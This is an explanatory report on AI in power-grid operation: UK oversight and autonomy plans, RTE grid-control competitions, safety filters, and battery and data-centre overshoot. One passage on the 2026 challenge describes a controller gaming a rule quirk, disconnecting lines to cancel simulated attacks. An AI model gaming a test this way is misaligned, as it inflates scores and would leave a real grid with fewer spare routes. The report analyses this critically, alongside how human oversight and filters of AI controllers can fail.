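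Skip rates could push engineers towards accepting AI advice. NESO publishes the rates and gives its engineers a tool that shows when they skip a cheaper offer. An engineer might sensibly save a battery's charge for the evening peak, but NESO's method assesses each five-minute period on its own, so this can count as a skip. If an AI recommends the cheapest option, an engineer who overrides it for a good reason may make the published figures worse.

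Loss of skill takes longer to appear. NESO's *Volta* project summary lists reduced reliance on scarce experts among the Scheduling Adviser's expected benefits. It also lists simpler handling of new generators, which NESO could add to the tool instead of training staff to know about them. Both would save effort and could help a new engineer learn the job. But an engineer who has never heard of a generator is less likely to notice that the tool is using it wrongly. Staff who seldom work through the 47 steps will also become slower at them, and they will most need to do those steps when the tool fails.

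Finally, approval can become a formality. Spending 30 seconds checking each of 200,000 instructions a month would take 1,667 hours, enough to occupy more than two people day and night, so engineers approve instructions in batches. They can check that a batch adds up to the right number of megawatts at a reasonable price, but not that every instruction in it makes sense. A batch might raise output by 300 MW in Scotland and lower it by 300 MW in the south of England. National supply would still equal demand, so the total would look harmless even if the change overloaded a line between the two regions. A separate program could search each batch for such problems and show the engineer only the suspicious ones, but the engineer would then miss any problem the program missed.

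### Would risk-based operation remove the margin for error?

Some of these errors do no harm today because the grid has capacity to spare. Part of that spare capacity comes from fixed rules about which faults the operator must prepare for. For example, NESO limits the power flowing between regions so that the network could withstand the loss of a double circuit, usually two sets of wires on the same towers. The rule applies on a calm day as well as in a thunderstorm, when such a fault is much more likely.

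Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, wants to change this. Her independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, was published in September 2026 as *The Grid We Need Now*. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), the review recommends using continual assessments of how likely disruptions are and how much damage they would do to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. This could cut the cost of preparing for fixed worst cases while maintaining or improving reliability. Yu also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

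Risk-based operation would reduce margins on days that look safe, because most of the savings would come from those days. Better forecasts already have this effect. Citing the same review, Xinhua reports that the British company Open Climate Fix halved the errors in NESO's solar forecasts and saved £30 million a year in reserve costs. On days that look dangerous, a risk-based operator could hold more reserve than the fixed rules require, so average reliability might well improve.

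The danger is a day when the model underestimates the risk and the operator holds too little reserve. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a shortfall larger than its reserve. It needs about 3.1 standard deviations of reserve, or 1,550 MW. If an AI halves the standard deviation to 250 MW, the same 0.1% risk requires only about 775 MW, so the operator stops paying for the rest.

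On an unfamiliar day, the AI does no better than the old forecast, and the standard deviation of its error is 500 MW again. The 775 MW of reserve then covers only about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance of a shortfall larger than the reserve is about 6%, or 60 times what the operator meant to accept. With the original 1,550 MW of reserve, the chance would have stayed at 0.1%. Real forecast errors probably include more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts, which would make even the 0.1% too low.

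Probabilistic forecasts could solve this problem if their ranges widened on unfamiliar days, because the operator would see the greater uncertainty and buy more reserve. But the model would have to detect that conditions are unfamiliar, and it is hard to verify that it can. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 independent days, or more than eight years, without a large shortfall to show that the daily risk is below 0.1%. A simpler precaution is a minimum reserve that applies whatever the AI forecasts. In the example, a minimum of 1,200 MW would keep the risk on the unfamiliar day below 1% and still save 350 MW compared with the old rule.

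When NESO lowered its minimum inertia, Bell asked for clearer evidence. It would be just as reasonable to ask for it whenever the operator reduces a margin because an AI has estimated a low risk.

### Giving AI more control in stages

One of the review's four groups of recommendations concerns clear governance for increasing autonomy. In her interim report, Yu described autonomy as letting certain grid operations run automatically "within defined parameters and safety frameworks", and warned that autonomy without suitable safety and assurance frameworks would bring new risks. People would set the limits in advance instead of approving every action. How much this protects the grid depends on who sets the limits and whether the AI can exceed them.

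In a vision published as a call for evidence on 8 September 2026, the UK government explores a future in which the energy system "largely runs itself", which it presents as a deliberately ambitious scenario, not a prediction. A control room engineer in that future might be legally responsible for the network's security but unable to examine the decisions of an AI that processes thousands of variables a second. The government also warns that expertise could erode and that companies might use AI in critical roles before they fully understand its behaviour. It suggests staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility.

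Shadow operation is good for finding ordinary mistakes, because the AI works with real data and its errors harm nobody. At NESO's current rate, engineers could compare about 200,000 instructions with the AI's choices in one month. But all of them would come from the same 30 days, and by the rule of three, a month without failures is still consistent with a system that fails on nearly one day in ten.

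Someone also has to investigate enough of the disagreements in a shadow trial to interpret them. When the AI selects a cheaper battery than the engineer did, it may have avoided a needless skip, or it may have missed a problem the engineer knew about. A shadow trial also can't show how engineers would treat the advice if they relied on it, or how other companies' automated systems would respond to the AI's instructions.

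In a staged approach, the operator would decide beforehand what evidence justifies advancing the AI a step and what would send it back one. The evidence for advancing could include a full winter in shadow mode, forecast errors below a set limit and successful tests with false data. Without such criteria, a heavy workload could lead the operator to advance the AI, as happened with the Swiss Optimizer.

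The government also calls for credible fallback options, including a return to less autonomous modes. It gives the example of a cloud computing provider that serves both the system operator and major generators, so one interruption affects them all. A fallback that ran on the same provider's computers would fail at the same time.

Returning to manual control would be difficult even with separate computers. Engineers could not send an instruction every 13 seconds by hand. They would have to balance the grid with fewer, larger changes, mostly from big power stations that were already running or could start quickly. The operator would have to keep enough of these stations available, which costs money, and let its staff practise without the AI. If the operator kept fewer stations on standby and fewer experts in the control room because it relied on the AI, it could lose the ability to return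 to manual control without anyone deciding to give it up.

The government's vision does not require any of these measures. In it, the government asks the industry how to introduce autonomy safely in stages and how to provide assurance for a whole system of interacting AI tools. Responses were due by 6 November 2026. The government intends to answer Yu's review in an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which Yu said in the interim report would come out before the end of the year.

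## AI agents tested on simulated grids

Operators can't safely let an untested AI run a live grid, so researchers test autonomous control on simulated ones. Much of this research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, and the organisers measure how well it runs a simulated grid and whether it avoids a blackout.

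The competitions cover only part of an operator's job. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the simulator itself keeps generation equal to demand and controls the voltage. The agent's task is to stop power lines from overloading. In most rounds it can also change the output of power stations, but it does this mainly to relieve lines. The results therefore provide evidence about cascades of overloaded lines, but little about frequency.

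### How an agent learns

RTE's free simulator, Grid2Op, divides time into five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the grid and chooses an action. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) gives the details for grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The description includes the output of each generator, the demand at each point, which lines are in service, and each line's load relative to its safe maximum. For the 118-substation grid, it contains 4,460 numbers.

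The agent can disconnect or reconnect lines, change the output of generators, and charge or discharge batteries if the grid has them. It can also rearrange a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are conductors that join lines, generators and customers. Moving some connections to the other busbar splits the substation electrically and changes the paths that power takes. A substation with n connections offers 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rearrangements, so 7 connections give 63 and 17 give 65,535. Rearranging a substation costs almost nothing, whereas operators have to pay power stations to change their output.

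The simulator then calculates the new power flows. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps, or 15 minutes, disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. If demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated, the run ends in failure. Otherwise it continues to the end of the scenario, usually a week to a month.

Most of the agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards instead of copying correct answers. Marchesini and colleagues reward their agents for surviving and penalise overloads and costs. Training aims to maximise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

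total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward an hour later counts for 89% of its value and one a day later for 6%. Training with that setting would do little to discourage an agent from actions that cause trouble the next day.

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical training method with two neural networks. One gives each action a probability, and the other predicts the total reward from the current state of the grid. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it leads to a higher total than predicted, and less likely if it leads to a lower one.

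An agent that began by picking at random from 70,000 actions would rarely find a useful one, so successful teams usually cut the list to between 200 and 2,000 first. They also added fixed rules, such as doing nothing unless a line is close to its limit.

### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

The first round used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, and agents could change only the network's connections. The organisers left out unexpected line failures because they would usually have made the task impossible on such a small grid. Only three teams finished all ten secret test scenarios, which lasted one to three days (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*).

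Longer tests revealed more failures. When Marot and colleagues ran three of the leading agents on a larger set of month-long scenarios, the agents failed 5, 9 and 11 of them. The agent with 11 failures was the only one that never simulated an action before taking it. In the winning team's own tests, reported in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (2019), an early version of its agent failed 7 of 200 scenarios. Later versions, which intervened only when a line came close to its limit, failed very few, but control was still poor in 12 of 200 scenarios lasting 18 days.

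In spring 2020 the organisers moved to a simulated grid of 36 substations and added planned maintenance. Later that year they ran two contests at once, each with 24 week-long test scenarios. In the robustness contest, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines without warning. In the adaptability contest, agents ran a grid of 118 substations with mixes of wind, solar and conventional power that had not appeared in training. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than taking no action, 80 for finishing a scenario, and up to 100 if it also cut costs.

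A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both contests, with average scores of 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that every agent failed to finish the same 9 of the 24 robustness scenarios and the same 7 of the 24 adaptability scenarios, so even the best agent ended in a simulated blackout in at least that many. Some of these failures were probably unavoidable. The organisers judged two of the nine robustness scenarios nearly impossible with the permitted actions, and three of the seven adaptability scenarios began with overloads too severe to fix.

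In one December scenario, the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. Over the next four hours, the Baidu agent kept the grid running with 20 actions, some in sequences too complex for human operators to work out easily. It then failed after another attack that Marot and colleagues said a person could most probably have handled. They concluded that the AI would be better as an assistant than as a fully autonomous operator.

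In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) measured how much losing lines affected the agents' performance. They ran agents from both 2020 rounds on the same grid with and without the opponent, which disconnected one of ten lines for four hours each day.

| Agent | Opponent present in its competition | Score without line attacks | Score with line attacks |
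|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness winner | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Robustness second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Robustness third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Leading agent from spring 2020 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple rule that only reconnects lines | Not applicable | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent from spring 2020 lost two-thirds of its score when lines began to fail. Training with failures seems to help, but Omnes and colleagues tested only one strong agent that had trained without them. The third-placed agent had trained with failures and still lost 29 points. It had the highest score on an undisturbed grid, so an operator choosing by that score would have picked it over an agent that did better when lines failed.

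Omnes and colleagues also checked how well each agent had prepared the grid for the next failure. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether another line would overload. The robustness winner did best. The second-placed agent generally prepared the grid no better than the simple reconnection rule, although it scored far higher in the competition. It apparently succeeded by reacting well after a failure, which would be less useful if another failure followed too quickly for it to react.

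The 2021 round introduced alarms, which earned an agent points if it warned a human operator in good time before a failure and correctly identified the area. Each agent could raise only a limited number of them. In 2022 the organisers returned to a grid of 118 substations, with seven batteries and less than 3% of electricity from fossil fuels. The winner combined learning with a search through possible future actions. The second- and third-placed agents used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning, but could not get better results with it.

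For the 2023 round, RTE and the Paris region divided the grid into three zones in which agents could act at the same time. The energy software company Artelys reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its agent scored highest, with 64.96, and that the next two scored 64.11 and 60.82. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, name another team as the winner and place Artelys second. Part of the score measured how well agents warned of line failures they could not handle, and Artelys did clearly better on this than its two closest rivals.

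The organisers also tested how moving from a simple simulator to a more realistic one affects an agent. The Artelys agent's score, measured without the warnings, fell by 7%, from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining on a few scenarios. The loss is small, but both environments were simulations, and a live grid could differ from either in ways that nobody has modelled.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

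Agents still often fail on the 2022 grid. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports average scores of 37 to 42 for five comparison agents. The best of them typically kept the grid running for a little over four days of each week, compared with 19 hours for an agent that did nothing. A simple program that picks the action with the greatest immediate benefit scored 37.91, only four points below the best.

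One controller did much better in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, which used an updated version of the 2023 competition grid, with 118 substations and 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller. It finished 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test, or 91%, and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each. It generates possible actions, simulates the next ten minutes for most of them and usually chooses the one with the lowest combined cost and risk of overload.

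The team had tried adding learned components, but these brought no detectable benefit, and one version performed worse after training than before. Reinforcement learning did help in the 2020 robustness contest, where it added about ten points to the second-placed agent's score. But all top ten teams in each 2020 contest also simulated actions before choosing one, and the 2026 controller relied on simulation even more. Much of the agents' success seems to come from checking their choices in an accurate model of the grid.

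The 2026 controller also benefited from a quirk in the challenge's rules. If a line that the opponent could attack was already out of service, the software cancelled any new attack in that region. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever it could. In 764 further runs on the team's own computers, it faced only 62 attacks and finished 706 runs. When the researchers stopped it from disconnecting these lines, it faced 2,378 attacks but still finished 679 runs, so the quirk explains only a small part of its success. Disconnecting lines this way on a real grid would be dangerous, because storms could still damage other lines and the grid would have fewer spare routes for power.

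These runs also give some evidence about balancing. A run can end because no permitted set of generator outputs meets demand within each station's limits, including how quickly its output can change. Seven of the full controller's 764 runs ended this way, and another 51 ended because the simulator could not complete its calculation, for example because no workable power flow existed. An existing optimisation program that was one part of the controller did far worse on its own, finishing only 70 runs and ending 485 with an impossible set of generator outputs. Inside the full controller, a simulation checked the program's proposals before they took effect.

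Dividing control between several agents makes the task harder. Marchesini and colleagues gave each agent part of a grid and found that agents trained with current methods struggled to coordinate, plan far ahead and respect physical limits. *RL2Grid* (2025), a single-agent benchmark with safety constraints based on operators' experience, also concludes that power grids remain difficult for reinforcement learning.

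Some researchers have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) pairs one with reinforcement learning on grids from the 2020 and 2022 competitions, so it also concerns line loading rather than frequency. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues survey such agents in power systems and three other fields. They find the same weaknesses in all four, including inadequate human oversight and a lack of safety guarantees when conditions change. They also warn that errors can accumulate when an agent repeatedly acts on the results of its earlier actions.

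A written instruction never to overload a line would not solve this. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither a prompt nor a training penalty is an enforceable constraint. Both make a forbidden action less likely but do not rule it out.

### Filtering an agent's actions

The usual technical safeguard is a filter between the agent and the grid. If a proposed action would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the closest action that would not. For changes in generation, "closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared differences:

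minimise (u₁ − p₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² + …

Here p₁ is the change the agent proposes for the first generator, and u₁ is the change the filter allows. The allowed changes must keep supply equal to demand, every generator within its range, and every predicted line flow within its limit.

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, connect a windy north to a city in the south. The north exports 900 MW, so each line carries 300 MW. An agent proposes to raise northern generation by 750 MW and lower southern generation by the same amount, because northern power is cheaper. Supply would still equal demand, but each line would carry (900 + 750) / 3 = 550 MW and be overloaded. The filter reduces the change to 600 MW, which brings each line to exactly 500 MW and keeps most of the saving. A real filter would also leave enough spare capacity for the other two lines to take over if one failed.

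Now suppose a fault has disconnected one of the three lines, but the filter's model still includes it because a status signal failed. The other two carry 450 MW each. The agent proposes to shift 300 MW of generation from south to north. The filter calculates a flow of (900 + 300) / 3 = 400 MW on each line and approves the change. After the change, the two working lines actually carry 600 MW each, 20% above their limit. If one of them disconnects, the other has to carry 1,200 MW and soon disconnects too. The south is then 1,200 MW short. If it has no other connections and too little reserve, its frequency falls until relays cut off customers.

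Live measurements of the flows would reduce this error but not eliminate it. From the measured 450 MW, the filter would calculate only 50 MW of room on each line. It would still divide any increase among three lines, so it would allow a shift of 150 MW. Each of the two working lines would then take 75 MW more and carry 525 MW.

Something similar happened in the 2026 challenge. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller used a set of numbers to predict how a change in generation would affect each line. These numbers depend on which lines are connected, but on the challenge's computers they kept their starting values throughout each scenario, even when the network changed, because the code read them from a copy of the grid that the platform never updated. The controller was partly protected because it started from measured flows and simulated most actions before taking them. In the three-line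 example, a filter could detect the problem by comparing its model with the measurements. The model would predict 300 MW on a line that carries nothing, and the filter could then block all changes until someone found the cause.

Deliberately falsified data could mislead a filter in the same way. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) includes such manipulation among the risks to power grids and to the AI that helps run them.

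Even with correct data, a filter enforces only the constraints that engineers have given it, so one that checks line flows may approve an action that leaves too little reserve. It may also approve a series of individually acceptable actions that together leave the grid with no good options. In the 2026 runs, generators sometimes drifted towards their minimum output, where they could not reduce supply further. At the end of runs that failed because no workable set of outputs existed, the generators could typically reduce output by only 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. Line loading did not indicate this difference.

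Dai and colleagues therefore want designers to build constraints into how an AI generates actions, instead of correcting the actions afterwards. This would help with long sequences, but the AI would still need data on which lines are connected. Disconnection relays don't need that data because they respond only to frequency.

### What a simulator can measure

Simulators let researchers compare controllers under identical weather, demand and faults. Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off one part of their controller at a time and repeated the same 764 runs. Without the part that prepares for planned outages, the controller completed 689 runs instead of 706. Operators could not run such an experiment on a live grid. Simulations also show when agents tend to fail. Agents tended to fail in winter in the 2020 robustness contest, and when renewable output was high in the adaptability contest.

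Repeated testing can make an agent look better than it is. In 2020, one team's agent scored ten points lower in the final test than in the practice scenarios because the team had tuned it too closely to those scenarios. The 2026 controller scored 72.93 in the validation phase, where its designers had compared 14 versions, and 64.39 in the final test. It finished five more scenarios in the final test than in validation, so the lower score may have another cause, which the team has not identified.

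A simulator cannot show how often an AI would fail on a live national grid. The 2026 controller failed in 19 of 208 weeks, or 9%. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing a year without a blackout. But failures were more common than they would be in practice, because the opponent's schedule allowed for an attack about every 32 hours in each of the three regions and no human operator could step in. The simulation also left out grid frequency and many kinds of faulty data, which makes failure look rarer. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. Even a perfect record over 208 weeks would not rule out a failure rate of 1.4% a week, by the rule of three.

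The competitions are even less informative about how many customers a failure would affect. A run ends as soon as any substation loses some of its demand, so the simulator doesn't show whether the failure would have stopped at one town or spread across the country. In the 2022 round, the organisers calculated the cost of a blackout as if all the remaining electricity in the scenario went undelivered, so an agent that cut off one town to save the rest of the grid would have received the same penalty as one that let the whole grid collapse at that moment.

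## Batteries, chargers and data centres that react all at once

In most of the simulated competitions, a single agent controlled the whole grid. On a national grid, thousands of batteries, solar farms, car chargers and data centres have their own controllers, and an agent trained alone has not been trained to operate alongside them. Even if each controller responds sensibly to a price or a voltage, their combined response can be far too large.

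### How overshoot happens

Suppose a grid is short of 500 MW and its operator publishes the national balance two minutes late. Ten companies each run a fleet of batteries that can supply or absorb 200 MW. One fleet discharging alone would cut the shortage to 300 MW. But the companies cannot see each other's decisions, so all ten discharge at once and leave the grid with a surplus of 1,500 MW. Two minutes later the surplus appears in the published figures, and all ten switch to charging.

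| Minutes after the fault | Latest published balance | What the fleets do | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Balanced | Nothing | 500 MW short |
| 2 | 500 MW short | All discharge | 1,500 MW surplus |
| 4 | 1,500 MW surplus | All charge | 2,500 MW short |
| 6 | 2,500 MW short | All discharge | 1,500 MW surplus |

The fleets have made the shortage five times as large as the original fault. An operator with 1,800 MW of reserve can easily cover 500 MW, but a shortage of 2,500 MW could trigger the disconnection relays. The operator's reserve would also respond, and it might make the swings worse because it takes time to withdraw.

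Gentler responses can prevent this, but only if they are gentle enough in total. Suppose there are N fleets and each supplies a fraction k of the last published shortage:

new shortage = original shortage − N × k × last published shortage

In each round, the gap between the shortage and the level where it would settle is multiplied by −Nk. The swings die away if Nk is less than 1, and grow until the batteries reach full power if it is more than 1. With k = 0.2, one fleet is stable (Nk = 0.2) but ten identical fleets are unstable (Nk = 2), so a company that tested its fleet without the other nine would not detect the problem.

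Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter derived a related condition in *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (2012). In their mathematical model, consumers respond to wholesale prices that depend on earlier demand. Prices become more volatile as consumers become more price-sensitive relative to producers, and the market may become unstable once consumers are more sensitive than producers. Neither this result nor the example of the ten fleets depends on AI.

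AI could worsen the problem, because controllers that learn from the same price history may end up responding at similar prices, and one popular program may run many fleets. It could also reduce the problem if controllers learn to predict how other fleets will respond and limit their own response.

### Price-driven swings in the Netherlands

Dutch suppliers, generators and traders are each responsible for any difference between their scheduled and actual electricity in every 15-minute period. They may also deviate from their schedules on purpose, according to *Balancing markets*, a guide from the Dutch grid operator TenneT. A company whose deviation helps the national balance earns money at the imbalance price, and one whose deviation worsens it pays. To guide this practice, known as passive balancing, TenneT publishes minute-by-minute figures for the reserve it is using and the price. Companies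 that manage home batteries, such as Zonneplan, have based their business on passive balancing, according to *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*.

Passive balancing saves TenneT from buying a lot of balancing energy, but fast equipment has started to overshoot. In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, presented evidence of this in *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal to change the national grid rules. In one example, the national imbalance swung by about 1 GW between 8 and 10 a.m. while four large sites switched on and off very quickly. Because the sites switched simultaneously, the association thought the weather was an unlikely cause. The swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the shared European grid, and TenneT's counterparts abroad repeatedly raised the matter with TenneT.

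Netbeheer Nederland also measured how far the imbalance in each minute differed from the average for its quarter-hour. The typical difference rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Some of this increase may be seasonal, since solar farms produce much more in summer.

The association blames the swings on the speed of the equipment and does not attribute them to AI. A fixed rule, such as switching off a solar farm whenever the price falls below zero, is enough to cause them. Some of the controllers probably use machine learning. Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), a post by a company that sells forecasting models to solar and wind farms, recommends more advanced models over fixed rules. Nobody appears to have shown which kind of controller contributed more. At a meeting in February 2025, the trade association Energie-Nederland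 said the exact source of the swings was still unknown.

Overshoot also makes the operator's reserves work against each other. Doucet (2023) explains in a dissertation that when a shortage suddenly becomes a surplus, the reserve for the shortage is still ramping down while the opposite reserve is already ramping up. TenneT assigns each quarter-hour one of four "regulation states", described in its *Balance delta*, based on the reserve it used. In state 2, when it had to regulate in both directions, it charges two different prices, partly to discourage passive balancing that overshoots. But according to the software company Withthegrid, companies don't learn that two prices apply until after the period has ended.

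State 2 occurred in 17% of hours in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Withthegrid reports that TenneT attributes the increase to fast equipment following the same price and to closer links with the European platform through which countries share reserve. The increase therefore does not measure overshoot alone.

### What TenneT tried

On 3 December 2024 TenneT temporarily increased the delay in its published figures from two minutes to five, hoping that companies would respond less to older information. The risk was that companies that kept responding would overshoot by more, because they would notice later that the shortage had ended. In February 2025 TenneT said that the swings had become somewhat smaller but were still too large to manage well. According to Spectral, TenneT later returned to the shorter delay and began adjusting the program that dispatches its reserve. Spectral compared the two delays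 and found that state 2 was equally common with either.

The grid operators' March 2025 proposal would have limited how fast equipment could respond to the published figures. Units of up to 500 MW could change their output by at most 20% of their capacity per minute, and larger ones by at most 100 MW per minute. TenneT chose 20% to match the minimum speed of its automatic reserve, so that the reserve could keep up.

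A simple approximation shows what such a limit can do:

overshoot = combined rate of response × delay in the published figures

Under the proposal, the ten 200 MW fleets could together add 400 MW per minute. They would cover the 500 MW shortage in 75 seconds, then keep adding power for two more minutes until the published figures showed that the shortage was over. The surplus would reach 800 MW, compared with 1,500 MW without the limit. With a five-minute delay in publishing the figures, all the fleets would reach full power before the figures showed the shortage was over, and the surplus would be 1,500 MW even with the limit.

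Energie-Nederland and the storage association Energy Storage NL accepted that the swings were a problem but advised against the limit. They argued it would be hard to enforce, because TenneT would have to prove that a battery had responded to the published figures and not to something else. They also pointed out that a percentage limit becomes weaker as more batteries connect. Twenty fleets of 200 MW each could add 800 MW per minute and still comply.

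Energie-Nederland asked whether publishing the balance in real time would solve the problem, since companies could then stop as soon as the shortage ended. TenneT agreed that this should prevent overshoot, but feared that some companies would use the information to create imbalances and profit from them. It also rejected ending publication, because it would then have to buy more reserve, leaving less of the flexible capacity for other uses.

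In January 2026 the grid operators withdrew the proposal and promised a broader one that year, in which they would pay more attention to whether speed limits were practical and enforceable (Netbeheer Nederland, *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid*, 2026).

### The Belgian price and its side effects

The Belgian grid operator, Elia, also publishes an imbalance price every minute, about two minutes late. Elia's *Real-time price design note II* (2025) treats oscillation as a growing risk, especially once many large batteries and wind farms respond to the price. It explains how the price formula itself can cause sudden responses.

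When the average imbalance since the start of the quarter-hour is 25 MW or less, the Belgian price stays close to a neutral value, because Elia does not want companies to respond. Just outside that range, the price can jump to the cost of the reserve in use. A change of 1 MW in the national balance could therefore send many batteries from rest to full power. Elia considered two replacement formulas. One would smooth the jump, but Elia concluded that it could still cause oscillations. The other would weight the cost of each type of reserve by how much Elia used, which produces fewer extreme prices but is harder to calculate in time for companies to use it. When it published the note, Elia had not chosen between them and planned to propose a formula in 2026.

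Elia also wants large batteries to sell automatic reserve instead of following the price. Each battery would then receive a specific instruction, and Elia could ask ten fleets for a total of 500 MW. But some smaller batteries and factories cannot easily take part in that market. Elia's summer outlook for 2026 still lists companies' responses to prices among the resources its control centre relies on.

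*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) used Belgian data from 2023 to simulate what would happen as more batteries followed the published price. Each simulated battery followed fixed rules, discharging above one price, charging below another and otherwise doing nothing. The researchers set different price thresholds for cautious and less cautious owners and limited how often each battery could charge and discharge. The batteries' responses changed the national balance, which changed the price two minutes later.

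In the simulation, adding 200 MW of batteries cut Elia's balancing costs by about 12.5%. As more joined, they began to overshoot, and from 450 MW upwards the costs were higher than with no additional batteries. The exact threshold is uncertain because the simulation adjusted reserve every minute, rather than every four seconds as Elia does, and left out reserve shared with other countries. Actual Belgian batteries supplied 640 MW during one hour in August 2026, according to oEnergetice.cz's *Batteries are no longer just an add-on*, but that figure covers all grid batteries, many of which may have been following other prices or selling reserve.

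The simulation also shows why the market might not correct the problem. Companies pay or earn according to their average deviation over 15 minutes. If a fleet supplies 200 MW for half the period and absorbs 200 MW for the other half, its average is zero, even though the grid has had to handle a 400 MW swing. As Bruninx and colleagues added batteries to the simulation, the one-minute imbalances changed markedly but the 15-minute averages hardly moved. Battery owners also continued to profit from following the price after doing so had begun to raise the operator's costs.

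Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators could penalise large overshoots or encourage owners to use more advanced controllers that account for their own effect on the price. A better-informed AI might be safer here than a fixed rule.

### Data centres in Virginia

Equipment can also respond together without following a price. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, but the fault remained, and the grid's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Data centres then cut their demand on the grid by about 1,500 MW, although the utility had not disconnected them.

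The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, traced the cause to the data centres' backup systems. These systems can run the computers on batteries during a short dip. Some also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch the building to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. This is a reasonable way to protect one building from an unreliable supply, but many data centres in the same area had similar settings and experienced the same dips.

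NERC's findings suggest that fixed settings in electrical equipment caused the computers to disconnect from the grid, and that no AI made that decision. Some of the computers may have been running AI programs, but that was not the cause.

Customers elsewhere kept their power. The frequency rose only to about 60.05 Hz because the grid of eastern North America is very large. Voltage also rose, so operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. The same loss of demand would be more serious on a smaller grid. On a 50 Hz grid with 120 GVA·s of inertia, a sudden surplus of 1,500 MW would make frequency rise at about 0.31 Hz per second until other equipment responded.

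Much of an operator's reserve exists to increase supply, but a loss of demand requires the opposite response. The resulting surplus can later become a shortage if the data centres all reconnect at once. If US data-centre demand reaches the 84 GW that CSIS forecasts for 2030, a loss of 1,500 MW would be less than 2% of it. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert about the risks of large computing loads. NERC alerts can require companies to report what they are doing, but they are not binding standards for equipment.

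### Theories of many AI controllers

The best-known attempt to model AI spreading through a grid comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts a game in which some companies generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each company tries to maximise its own benefit, and all lose if supply and demand differ. The researchers gave some companies AI and measured everyone's combined benefit, which they call social welfare.

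In the main experiment, an ordinary company could consider only actions close to its current one, while a company with AI could consider every possible action. Companies changed their decisions one at a time, usually choosing a good option but occasionally picking a bad one at random. The researchers ran 50 simulations, each of 1,000 steps, for several levels of AI use.

With one or three AI users on each side of the market, social welfare rose and stayed high. With six or more on each side, it rose faster, but in more of the simulations it later fell to a much lower level and got stuck there. A company with AI could make a very large change by mistake, and the next company often could not make up for it. Companies without AI also made mistakes, but smaller ones, because their choices were limited.

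When Tapia and colleagues then restricted the companies with AI to small changes as well, the system became stable, but welfare was lower than with a few unrestricted AI users. Giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a greater tendency to choose the best option did not cause the same collapse, so the danger in this model comes from the size of the changes that AI can make.

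This is weak evidence about real grids. The model represents AI only as a longer list of options, so a person with the same list would behave identically. Companies in the model act one at a time, which leaves out the simultaneous response that caused the Dutch swings. The model also has no overloaded lines or power cuts, so a fall in social welfare does not mean anyone loses supply. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and they present their own results as a reason for further research.

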